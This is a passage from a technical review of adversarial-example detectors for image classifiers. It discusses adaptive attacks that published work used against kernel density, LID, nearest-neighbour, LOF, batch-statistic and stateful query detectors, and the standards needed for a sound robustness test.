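They set $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training images. The term reaches zero only when the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images, which is a much stricter requirement than passing a threshold that flags a few per cent of clean data.

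The search needs the logarithm because $K$ is almost zero far from the training images, so its gradient there is too small to be useful. When the nearest training image dominates the sum, $-\log K$ behaves like the squared distance to that image, so minimizing it moves the features towards the nearest member of the wrong class, however far away it is.

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two phases. They first made an ordinary adversarial image, which the detector usually caught, and then adjusted it until the detector accepted it. This let them choose a different $c$ for each phase. To save time, they calculated the density from a random sample of 100 training images.

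The attack evaded the detector on MNIST, but the mean $L_2$ size of its changes rose from 2.05 to 3.81. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that is a rise from about 7% to 14% of the full brightness range, which people can begin to notice. Kernel density forced attackers to make larger changes to handwritten digits but gave no protection on small photographs. Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to kernel density's similarity to a nearest-neighbour classifier, since a closely related method was already known to help on MNIST.

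### The dispute over local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues attacked their own LID detector by adding the LID score to the Carlini-Wagner objective, just as Carlini and Wagner had added kernel density. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and searched for the best weight for the LID term between 0.001 and 1,000,000. Against a detector that used LID only at the layer just before the softmax, the attack failed for 100% of the images on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN. Against the full detector, which used every layer, it failed every time. Ma and colleagues concluded that adding LID to the objective did not make detection harder.

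The test of the full detector had an obvious gap, because the attack tried to lower the LID score at only one layer while the detector used the scores from all layers. This gap does not explain why the attack also failed on the single-layer detector. Athalye and colleagues suspected that the search had got stuck, because the attack had no limit on perturbation size.

They traced the problem to the choice of neighbours. For a fixed set of neighbours, the LID formula is smooth and has a gradient. But the neighbours change as the image moves, and the gradient does not reflect the points that are about to become neighbours.

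The earlier example of an input with neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 shows the effect. Its LID estimate was about 12.5. The estimate falls if the furthest neighbour becomes more distant relative to the others, so an attacker following the gradient tends to move the input away from that neighbour. If a step increases that distance from 4 to 4.4 and leaves the other three unchanged, the formula predicts an estimate of 6.6. But if another reference point lies at 4.05, it becomes the new fourth neighbour, and the estimate falls only to 11.2.

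Athalye and colleagues then dropped the LID term. They attacked the classifier alone but asked for high-confidence errors, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.015, or about 4 of 255 brightness steps. Classification accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of clean ones. They obtained this result with a detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack and with one that they trained themselves on the fast gradient sign method. (Their summary table instead gives an accuracy of 5% with a limit of 0.031. A larger limit should only help the attacker, so the two figures don't quite fit together, but both are very low.)

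So an attacker who ignored the detector did far better than one who tried to evade it. Ma and colleagues' low-confidence attack left images just inside the wrong class, and the term added to lower their LID gave the search poor directions for doing so. High-confidence attacks move images further into the wrong class, where, as explained earlier, the LID can be normal even if the attack doesn't use the detector's gradient.

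Ma et al. told Athalye et al. that they did not intend LID as a defence. The result still undermines Ma et al.'s view that a high LID is a property of adversarial regions. Athalye et al. suggest that the high LID may be a by-product of certain attacks.

Aldahdooh and colleagues later reported that LID caught 99.2% of images from a strong attack on CIFAR-10, which seems to contradict this. A likely explanation is that their detector was trained on examples of that attack. Athalye and colleagues' two detectors were trained only on low-confidence or fast gradient images. An unsupervised detector would have no attack examples to train on, so the later result is little evidence that it would catch such an attack.

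### Deep k-nearest neighbours

A detector that counts the labels of neighbours seems to give an attacker no gradient to follow. A tiny change to the pixels usually doesn't change the list of neighbours, so the count stays the same until a neighbour drops out, and then it jumps.

Papernot and McDaniel had tried to attack their method without using the count. They chose a training image from another class and changed the input until its first-layer features resembled that image's. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* repeated this attack on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, and accuracy stayed at 88.9%.

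The attack asks for more than it needs. It tries to match one particular image at the first layer and relies on the resemblance lasting through the rest of the network, although it would be enough for most of the neighbours to come from the wrong class. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* therefore selects $m$ nearby training images from a wrong class and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda} S\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x')\|_2 - \eta_\lambda\big), \qquad S(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha u}}.$$

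Here $f_\lambda$ gives the features at layer $\lambda$, and $\eta_\lambda$ is the typical distance from a training image to its $k$-th neighbour at that layer. The function $S$ rises smoothly from close to 0 for an image near enough to be a neighbour to close to 1 for one that is too far away.

With $\alpha = 4$, as in the experiments, and $\eta_\lambda = 1$, a training image at distance 1.2 contributes 0.69, with a slope of about 0.86. An image at distance 3 contributes almost exactly 1, with a slope of 0.001. The search therefore concentrates on images close to becoming neighbours rather than distant ones.

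This attack cut accuracy to 17.4% under the same pixel limit. When both attacks made changes with a mean $L_2$ size of about 3.4, accuracy was 0.6% under the new attack and 50.0% under the old one. The attacker in these tests knew the network, the training images, the calibration images and all the settings.

Credibility still partly separated adversarial images from clean ones. Most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.1, while about 55% of clean images scored above 0.9. In the illustrated case, the first-layer neighbours still came mainly from the correct class. But rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.8% to 91.2%, and still missed 28% of the adversarial images made with a pixel limit of 0.2 and 43% of those made with a limit of 0.3. The attack, which did not try to raise credibility, succeeded on about 83% of images at the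 first limit and on all of them at the second, so roughly 23% and 43% of images were misclassified without being detected.

Even this attack exaggerated how robust nearest-neighbour methods are. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved it in several ways:

- They recalculated the neighbour distance and the selected training images as the search progressed, because the original values become outdated when the image moves.
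- They pushed the image away from nearby members of its own class as well as towards a wrong one.
- They repeated the search from several starting points, including nearby images of other classes.
- They replaced the smooth switch with a term that keeps a useful gradient at large distances.

They compared the attacks on a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that distinguished threes from fives. With $k = 1$, an exact but very slow method can find the smallest possible perturbation, which shows how far the faster attacks are from the minimum.

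| Attack | Mean $L_2$ size, $k = 1$ | Time | Mean $L_2$ size, $k = 5$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 2.48 | 30 hours | – | – |
| Approximate version of the exact search | 2.48 | 2 hours | 3.25 | 44 hours |
| Attack from 2019 | 3.43 | 1 minute | 3.98 | 1 minute |
| Improved attack from 2020 | 2.75 | 5 minutes | 3.09 | 5 minutes |

At $k = 1$, the 2019 attack produced perturbations 39% larger than necessary, and the improved attack produced perturbations 11% larger than necessary. A researcher who had used only the older attack would have mistaken the excess for robustness in the classifier. At $k = 5$, the smallest successful perturbation can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible neighbour sets to search.

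Sitawarin and Wagner also attacked deep k-nearest neighbours, a single-layer version of it, and a third defence that searches for neighbours in compressed features. All three could look robust under a weaker attack, but under the improved attack none seemed more robust than a network with ordinary adversarial training.

### When the two goals conflict

An attack can also fail when both loss terms have good gradients, because fooling the classifier and evading the detector may require opposite changes to the input. Optimizing the sum of the two terms can then improve one while worsening the other.

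Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is $u = (1, 0)$ and the best direction for evading the detector is $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$. A combined step in the direction $u + wv$ helps with both goals only if $w$ lies between 0.8 and 1.25. A smaller weight makes the image easier to detect, and a larger one moves it back towards its correct label. Both directions change as the image moves, so a weight that works at the start may fail later.

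*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) solves this by working on one goal at a time. While the classifier still gives the correct label, the attack follows $u$ but first removes the part that affects the detector:

$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v = (1, 0) + 0.8 \times (-0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).$$

This step is perpendicular to $v$, so a small step makes progress along $u$ while leaving the detector's score almost unchanged. Once the classifier gives the wrong label, the attack instead takes steps perpendicular to $u$ that make progress along $v$. Against four recent detectors, the attack reduced classification accuracy to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the images.

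*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) restates this rule with what seems to be a mistake. Read in the usual notation, its formula starts with a gradient and subtracts a vector parallel to it. The result points along the original gradient or directly against it, so the conflict remains. The paper proposes training a detector against attacks that adapt to it. The attacker changes the image to increase the detector's error, and the defender changes the detector to reduce that error. This may produce a stronger detector, but the detector no longer learns from clean data alone.

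### Standards for an adaptive test

By 2020, researchers had begun to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the original papers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that a tester has to tailor the attack to each defence.

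This makes it impossible to certify a detector by running a standard program, but some results do show that an attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed.
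- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger permitted perturbation doesn't increase the success rate.

The LID test clearly showed the third sign. The second also loosely applies, because an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore the detector and so should never do worse than one who doesn't know about it.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each image by the best attack against it instead of averaging over attacks. If one attack gets past a detector on half of the images and another does so on the other half, the average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. They advise against treating an attack's slowness as evidence of robustness, since an attacker can spend more time. The designers should settle every detail of the detector before the final test. If they change it afterwards, the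 attacker needs a chance to adapt again.

Carlini and Wagner ask for tests on more than MNIST and for public code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because those had no published code. Ma and colleagues had released their code, which made it easier for others to find the problem with their test.

### Attacking local outlier factor

LOF's score, like LID's, depends on which reference points are the nearest neighbours, and this dependence undermined the attack on LID. The example with eight points on a line shows how it could mislead an attacker's search.

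Suppose the classifier gives the wrong label to any input above 0.55, and the detector flags LOF scores above 1.8. An attack starts with an input at 0.6, which has a score of 2.33. The score falls towards the tight group, so following the gradient moves the input down to 0.55, where the score is still 2.0. Any further step would restore the correct label, so the search stops and reports a failure.

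In the other direction, the score climbs to almost 16 near 2.6, then drops to about 1.6 just above 3.15, where both nearest neighbours belong to the loose group. The detector accepts an input there although it is almost two units from the nearest clean point. A search that starts inside the loose group and works back towards the original would easily find such an input, which is why Sitawarin and Wagner started some of their searches from images of other classes.

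The example concerns features, but an attacker of a real network can change only the pixels. No permitted perturbation might produce the required features. To find out, a tester would need to search from several starting points, using an objective that anticipates changes in the nearest neighbours. A plain gradient search on the LOF score could miss most of the weaknesses.

### A density score combined with two other tests

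A 2025 detector based on LOF has been tested against adaptive attacks. It uses local reachability density but skips LOF's last step, which compares that density with the density of the neighbours. It therefore loses LOF's ability to adapt to groups of different density, but its designers measured higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the density alone than with LOF.

The detector calculates three scores for each image:

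- The density score uses ten features from a convolutional layer and eight neighbours. It rescales each feature by its normal variation and uses feature bagging.
- Whitening is Hendrycks and Gimpel's test on the low-variance principal components, which owed its success on MNIST to the blank borders.
- Feature squeezing is the test described earlier, applied with both blurring and reduced colour depth.

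A Gaussian mixture model then learns which combinations of the three scores are normal. It describes the clean data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i),$$

where $h$ holds the three scores, and $\pi_i$, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the weight, centre and shape of each cloud. The detector flags an image if $p(h)$ is lower than it is for 90% of clean images, so it should flag about 10% of clean inputs. A combination can be unusual even if each score is ordinary by itself.

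The detector is not strictly unsupervised, because its designers use attack examples to choose its features. From a random pool of up to 500 features, they pick the ten that change most under the fast gradient sign method.

For the adaptive test, they added the detector's score to the Carlini-Wagner objective and allowed perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of up to 5. They tested the older detectors the same way. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The networks were specially trained to make detection easier, and each row uses the training that worked best for that detector against DeepFool.

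| Detector | Ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Local reachability density alone | 0.621 | 0.516 |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | 0.707 | 0.489 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.513 | 0.453 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.647 | 0.474 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.744 | 0.484 |
| Whitening | 0.758 | 0.792 |
| Density, whitening and squeezing combined | 0.818 | 0.745 |

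Accuracy here covers both clean and attacked images. If the two groups were the same size and each detector flagged 10% of clean images, a detector with an accuracy of 0.516 would catch 13% of the attacks. The combined detector, at 0.745, would catch 59%, and whitening, at 0.792, would catch 68%.

The result for whitening is hard to believe. Carlini and Wagner had already beaten this test in 2017 by leaving the low-variance components of the image unchanged, and on CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference even for ordinary attacks. Whitening depends on those components in a simple way, so an attacker can remove them from every step of the search:

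$$\delta' = \delta - VV^\top\delta,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the components that the detector watches. The new perturbation $\delta'$ has no effect on the score, unless the attack has to clip some pixels to keep them within the valid range. A general search that merely adds the score to the objective may never discover this. Whitening's high accuracy therefore suggests that the attack was weak, and the same attack produced the combined detector's 0.745.

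Other results show the second of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Whitening did better against the adaptive attack than against the ordinary one. The combined detector's accuracy also rose, from 0.958 to 0.989 on MNIST and from 0.803 to 0.896 on CIFAR-10 with another classifier, VGG-13. An attacker with full knowledge could have reused the ordinary attack, so these increases show that the adaptive search missed evasions that the ordinary attack had found.

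The test may have undercounted successful attacks. The attack processed images in batches of 64 and, according to its description, succeeded only if it worked on every image in the batch. If it had a 99% chance of fooling both the classifier and the detector on each image, independently of the others, it would succeed on only 53% of full batches. At 95% per image, it would succeed on 4%. The test also counted an attack as detected if the classifier still gave the correct label, so failed attacks raised the detector's measured accuracy.

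Some of the detector's steps can also disrupt a gradient search. Reducing an image's colour depth involves rounding, and the density score depends on neighbours that can change during the search. Attackers usually deal with these problems by using a smooth substitute for rounding and searching from several starting points, but neither appears in the description of the attack.

Two tables give different accuracies, 0.619 and 0.544, for the combined detector under adaptive attack on STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The first table seems to use a network trained on adversarial examples, because the detector had done best with that network against DeepFool. The second uses a network trained with reverse cross-entropy, a loss that spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. The results for ordinary attacks fit this explanation, but the VGG-13 entry doesn't,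 because both tables give 0.896 where the same rule should have produced two different values. On the same assumptions as before, the detector catches about 34% of the attacks on STL-10 according to the first table and 19% according to the second.

The density score contributes little to the detector. Removing only that score lowered accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 by 0.054, compared with 0.191 for removing only whitening and 0.197 for removing only feature squeezing. Against the fast gradient sign method, the detector did slightly better without the density score.

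A weak attack can still show that a detector is weak. This attack reduced the accuracy of kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance to below 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the results of earlier attacks on the first two. It also left the LOF-derived density barely better than guessing, and a stronger attack could only make it perform worse. The combined detector's result of 0.745 is much less certain because it depends largely on a whitening test that attackers already know how to avoid.

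## Attackers with partial knowledge, and detectors that compare many inputs

The attackers in the last section could inspect the network, the detector and usually the reference images, but many real attackers can't. Someone trying to fool a commercial service such as Clarifai or Google Cloud Vision can send it pictures and read the labels it returns, but the company keeps the network on its own servers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) argue in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that such a company also has options that most research ignores, because it can record what each user sends and close suspicious accounts.

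This is the strongest argument for using a detector as one layer of a defence. The detector only has to make attacks expensive for someone who must guess how it works and who loses money or an account with each failed attempt. A robust classifier or a human reviewer can handle some of the attacks that get through. The strength of this argument depends on how much harder attacks are without knowledge of the detector, and on how much defenders gain by comparing many inputs.

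### A secret reference set

Carlini and Wagner tested whether a kernel density detector on MNIST is harder to evade when the attacker doesn't have the data used to build it. The defender built the detector from the first 95% of the training images. The attacker knew the classifier but had only the remaining 5%, about 3,000 digits, and used them to build a substitute detector. Images designed to evade the substitute also evaded the real detector, and the perturbations were no larger than when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and detector.

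This isn't surprising, because kernel density is an average over the reference images of one class, and an attacker without those images can roughly estimate the same average using about 300 other digits of that class from the same source. Even the full-knowledge attack used only 100 images.

The same probably holds for LOF, although Carlini and Wagner didn't test it. With a nineteenth as many reference images, neighbours in 20 dimensions would be about 16% farther away, by the earlier formula for reference sets that are too small. LOF divides one density by another, so this change of scale mostly cancels out. The individual neighbours would still differ, so an attacker would have to aim well below the likely threshold.

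Keeping the classifier secret helps the defender more. Carlini and Wagner also attacked a network that its designers had retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. They gave the attacker one half of the MNIST training data and the defender the other half, and each side trained its own network. Against an undefended network, this attack succeeded 98% of the time. Its mean $L_2$ perturbation was 5.1, large enough for people to notice, compared with 2.05 for an attacker who could see the network. Adding the detector raised the mean by only 4%, to 5.3.

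These tests favor the attacker in one respect, because both sides drew their images from the same public dataset. A company whose reference images come from its own cameras or customers may be harder to imitate.

### Other confidence settings and other networks

An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can also be hard to detect. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, examined two choices that an attacker makes whether or not there is a detector: how confident the misclassification should be, and which network to attack when making the images.

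They used Ma and colleagues' networks and LID detector, with 1,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset. Besides the Carlini-Wagner attack, they tried the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. In the first test, they trained each detector on the attack and confidence $\kappa$ it would later face. In the second, they trained it on all five confidence levels together. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

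| Confidence $\kappa$ | Carlini-Wagner AUROC, same $\kappa$ in training | Carlini-Wagner caught, same $\kappa$ | Carlini-Wagner caught, all five levels | Elastic-net caught, same $\kappa$ | Elastic-net caught, all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89.2% | 44.6% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65.4% | 43.1% | 60.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43.2% | 42.7% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 43.7% | 44.3% | 44.6% |
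| 40 | 0.829 | 40.4% | 41.7% | 41.3% | 43.1% |

The 89.2% in the first row is for the setting Ma and colleagues used. Raising the confidence to 20 halves the detection rate, even though the detector was trained on examples of that exact attack. On MNIST, the rate falls from 58.6% to 36.8%.

Lu and colleagues were surprised that training on five times as many adversarial examples made the detector worse. On CIFAR-10, it got worse almost entirely at low confidence, and above a confidence of 20 the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result. One likely reason is that the logistic regression uses a single weight for each layer. If low-confidence and high-confidence images produce different patterns across the layers, a detector with weights that suit the majority will miss the rest.

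So training a detector on the same attack used to test it isn't always enough, although such training probably explains LID's 99.2% detection rate in Aldahdooh and colleagues' test. Lu and colleagues don't report false positive rates, though, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

For the second choice, they made the images on Carlini and Wagner's networks and tested them on Ma and colleagues' networks. The detector had again been trained on images from the same attack at the same confidence, but those images were made on its own network. On MNIST, 98% of the elastic-net images with $\kappa = 40$ fooled the classifier. The detector flagged 31% of all the images, and 68% fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

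On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 23% of these images, which understates its effect because about 69% of them did not fool the classifier anyway. The detector cut the share of images that caused an undetected error from 31% to 19%. So on both datasets, it prevented roughly a third of the errors that the attack would otherwise have caused, but an attacker can easily compensate by making a few extra images.

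### Testing a batch of inputs at once

A hundred adversarial images may look abnormal as a group even if each one looks normal alone. If every image in a batch is slightly unusual in the same way, the differences add up, while the ordinary variation between images averages out.

Grosse and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2017, as Carlini and Wagner describe. The defender has a set $X$ of clean images and a second set $Y$ that is either entirely clean or entirely adversarial, and wants to know which. The test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets:

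$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)].$$

Here $k$ is a similarity score that falls with distance, such as the bump function from kernel density. The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the third is twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same source, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.50 within each set and 0.45 between them, the result is 0.10.

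To test whether 0.10 is unusually large, the defender pools all the images, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the discrepancy. The defender repeats this many times and concludes that the original sets differ if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy of at least 0.10. This procedure, called a permutation test, needs no attack examples and no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

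When Carlini and Wagner tried the test on their own attack, it found no significant difference in a set of 100 MNIST images. It also failed on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. The attack alters a CIFAR-10 image so little, compared with the distance between two different photographs, that the similarities barely change. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need substantial changes before they could detect adversarial examples.

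Later researchers made such changes, mainly by comparing a classifier's features instead of the images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, go further and replace MMD with a combination of two statistics. They argue that MMD mostly responds to a shift in the average, whereas an attack may change the features' spread or stability.

The first, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the features in the two sets. With the similarity score that they use, an image's similarity to itself is 1, so the spread of a set $Z$ is

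$$V(Z) = 1 - \text{average similarity between different members of } Z,$$

and the statistic is $(V(X) - V(Y))^2$. If the average similarity is 0.60 among clean images and 0.45 in the new batch, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and the statistic is 0.0225. It responds equally to a batch that is too spread out and to one that is too tightly packed. Moving every feature vector in the batch by the same amount wouldn't change it at all.

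The second statistic measures how stable each image's features are under random noise. The detector adds noise to each image several times and records the covariance matrix of the resulting features. It then uses MMD to compare the matrices of the new batch with those of the clean images. Zhou and colleagues expect the features of adversarial images to vary more erratically because these images tend to lie near decision boundaries, though high-confidence attacks may be an exception.

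The detector puts the two statistics in a vector $T$ and calculates $T^\top \Sigma^{-1} T$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the statistics vary together in random batches of clean data. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent limited to 4 brightness steps out of 255. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught every batch of 10 adversarial images, while an MMD test on the same kind of features caught 29%. They also ran an adaptive attack that raised the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's statistic. The table gives the share of all-adversarial batches that each version caught, with a separate adaptive attack for each statistic.

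| Images in the batch | Spread alone: ordinary / adaptive | Stability alone: ordinary / adaptive | Combined: ordinary / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% / 19% | 49% / 39% | 100% / 82% |
| 20 | 100% / 33% | 83% / 71% | 100% / almost 100% |
| 50 | 100% / 61% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 100% |

The spread statistic detects attacks perfectly until an attacker takes it into account, and then it becomes weak. The combination remains much more effective, and its detection rate rises with batch size because even a small remaining difference becomes visible in enough images. However, the designers tested it with their own attack, which may not have been the strongest. That attack kept increasing the classification loss even after the label was wrong, which is all an attacker needs. An attack that stopped there would have more freedom to make the batch look normal. The combined objective also runs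 the risk described earlier, that progress on one goal undoes progress on the other.

An attacker can avoid the test more simply by mixing in clean images. In batches of 50 under the ordinary attack, the combined detector caught 90% when 20 images were adversarial and 35% when 10 were. With 10 adversarial images, the spread statistic alone caught 78%, so adding the stability statistic weakened the detector in that case.

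Rare attacks are diluted far more. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, only about 5% of batches of 50 contain any, and the test can't detect a single adversarial image in a batch. A defender would therefore have to group inputs by user or some other source, so that one attacker's images end up in the same batch.

The false alarm rate is also per batch, not per image. A service that receives a million clean inputs a day and tests them in batches of 50 would run 20,000 tests and raise about 1,000 false alarms, each covering 50 images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the data can also trigger the test if it alters the spread or stability of the features. They present the detector as a monitor that activates other defences, not as a replacement for detectors that test single images.

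### Watching a user's successive queries

Attackers who can't see inside a network can still find adversarial examples by trial and error. They send many slightly different versions of an image and use the network's answers to work out which changes bring it closer to a wrong label. Chen and colleagues designed a detector for this search. It flags an input that is too close to the same user's earlier inputs, whereas LOF and the other neighbour scores flag an input that is too far from clean images.

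The detector uses a separate network, the similarity encoder, to turn each query into 256 numbers. This network was trained to give similar numbers to an image and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the 50 nearest of the user's stored queries and raises an alarm if the average is too small. Chen and colleagues, who trained the encoder, set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if someone sent them in random order. Real users may upload several shots of the same scene, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

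The company closes the account after each alarm and the attacker has to open another, so the number of alarms shows how many accounts an attack uses up. One standard attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms, and another needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both rates work out to one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

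Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query, which they call query blinding. For example, the attacker changes an image's brightness, hoping that the detector won't match it to earlier queries but the classifier will still give it the same label. The most effective disguise came from a network trained to change an image as much as possible without changing its label. This attack succeeded on 76% of images but set off 97 alarms on average. It set off only 12 against a detector that compared raw pixels instead of using the similarity encoder.

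They also estimated the cost of avoiding all alarms by flushing out the stored queries with unrelated pictures. If the company stored the last 10,000 queries, one adversarial image would cost an attacker about $1,500 at Google's prices, compared with $20 without the detector.

Recording queries doesn't help against an attacker who makes the adversarial image on another network and submits it only once. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. This cut the success rate of one such attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, roughly the same as the new classifier's error rate on clean images, which had risen from 7.8% to 14.6%. The detector also can't stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified image, since a classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about one in every 13 ordinary images.

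Later evidence is much less favourable. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked Chen and colleagues' detector with six existing methods, spreading the queries over several accounts. Every method succeeded on at least 98% of images, and the average number of accounts needed ranged from 2 to 21 depending on the method. Among the methods that used only the model's labels, the most efficient needed 146 queries and 3 accounts.

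Part of the drop from 97 accounts to 3 comes from an easier goal. Chen and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance, while this attack could produce any wrong label, which would be enough for many real attackers. The rest comes from attacks that need fewer queries. Changing the detector's threshold can't help against an attack that finishes before the detector has collected 50 queries.

*Blacklight* (2020) had already pointed out that attackers could evade detection by spreading their queries over multiple accounts, and proposed a detector that compares each query with those of all users. The detector reduces an image to 50 short codes calculated from its pixels, and rejects the query if about half of them match those of a stored image. Standard attacks failed completely against it in Feng and colleagues' tests.

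Feng and colleagues defeated the detector by using its rejections to adjust the noise in their attack. An attack has to send noisy copies of an image, and the detector rejects them as duplicates if they have too little noise. Their attack first sends a few copies with a medium amount of noise. If the detector rejects too many, the attack tries more noise, and otherwise less, halving the range of possible noise levels each time. It soon finds the smallest amount of noise that the detector accepts, and replaces any copy that is still rejected with a new one.

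On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate of one attack on the *Blacklight* detector from 0% to 99%. The attack took about 1,540 queries, compared with 900 against an undefended network. Across the attacks tested, the additional cost ranged from less than $1 to about $18 per image. Raising the detector's threshold increased its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images.

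Refusals are also hard to hide. If the service answers a suspicious query with a random label, an attacker may detect the randomness from the answers. A user who sends the same unaltered picture twice may also get a wrong label.

These attacks also matter for LOF, because any system that visibly rejects inputs reveals information about its threshold. An attacker who starts with no knowledge of a LOF detector could similarly search for its limits by observing which images it accepts and rejects.

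*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a paper on query detectors, considers attackers who keep the important part of an image and change everything around it, which defeats ordinary similarity measures.

### Attackers outside the laboratory

All of this evidence comes from attacks staged by researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues asked what real attackers do. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team couldn't identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

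*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it. The measurements it uses also depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels. The paper therefore treats simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

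If that is right, tests with adaptive attacks overstate the danger that many systems face today, and a detector that fails them may still be useful. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence, because an attacker who evades a system may never be noticed. The claim also gives the detectors little support, because most of their good results come from tests with gradient attacks, and a detector that recognizes the traces of those attacks may miss blind changes that leave different traces.

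Attackers without access to gradients may also get similar results, though more slowly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best one each time, otherwise following the same strategy as a gradient attack. These observations concern attackers' behaviour and do not measure how LOF or a related detector performs in a deployed system.
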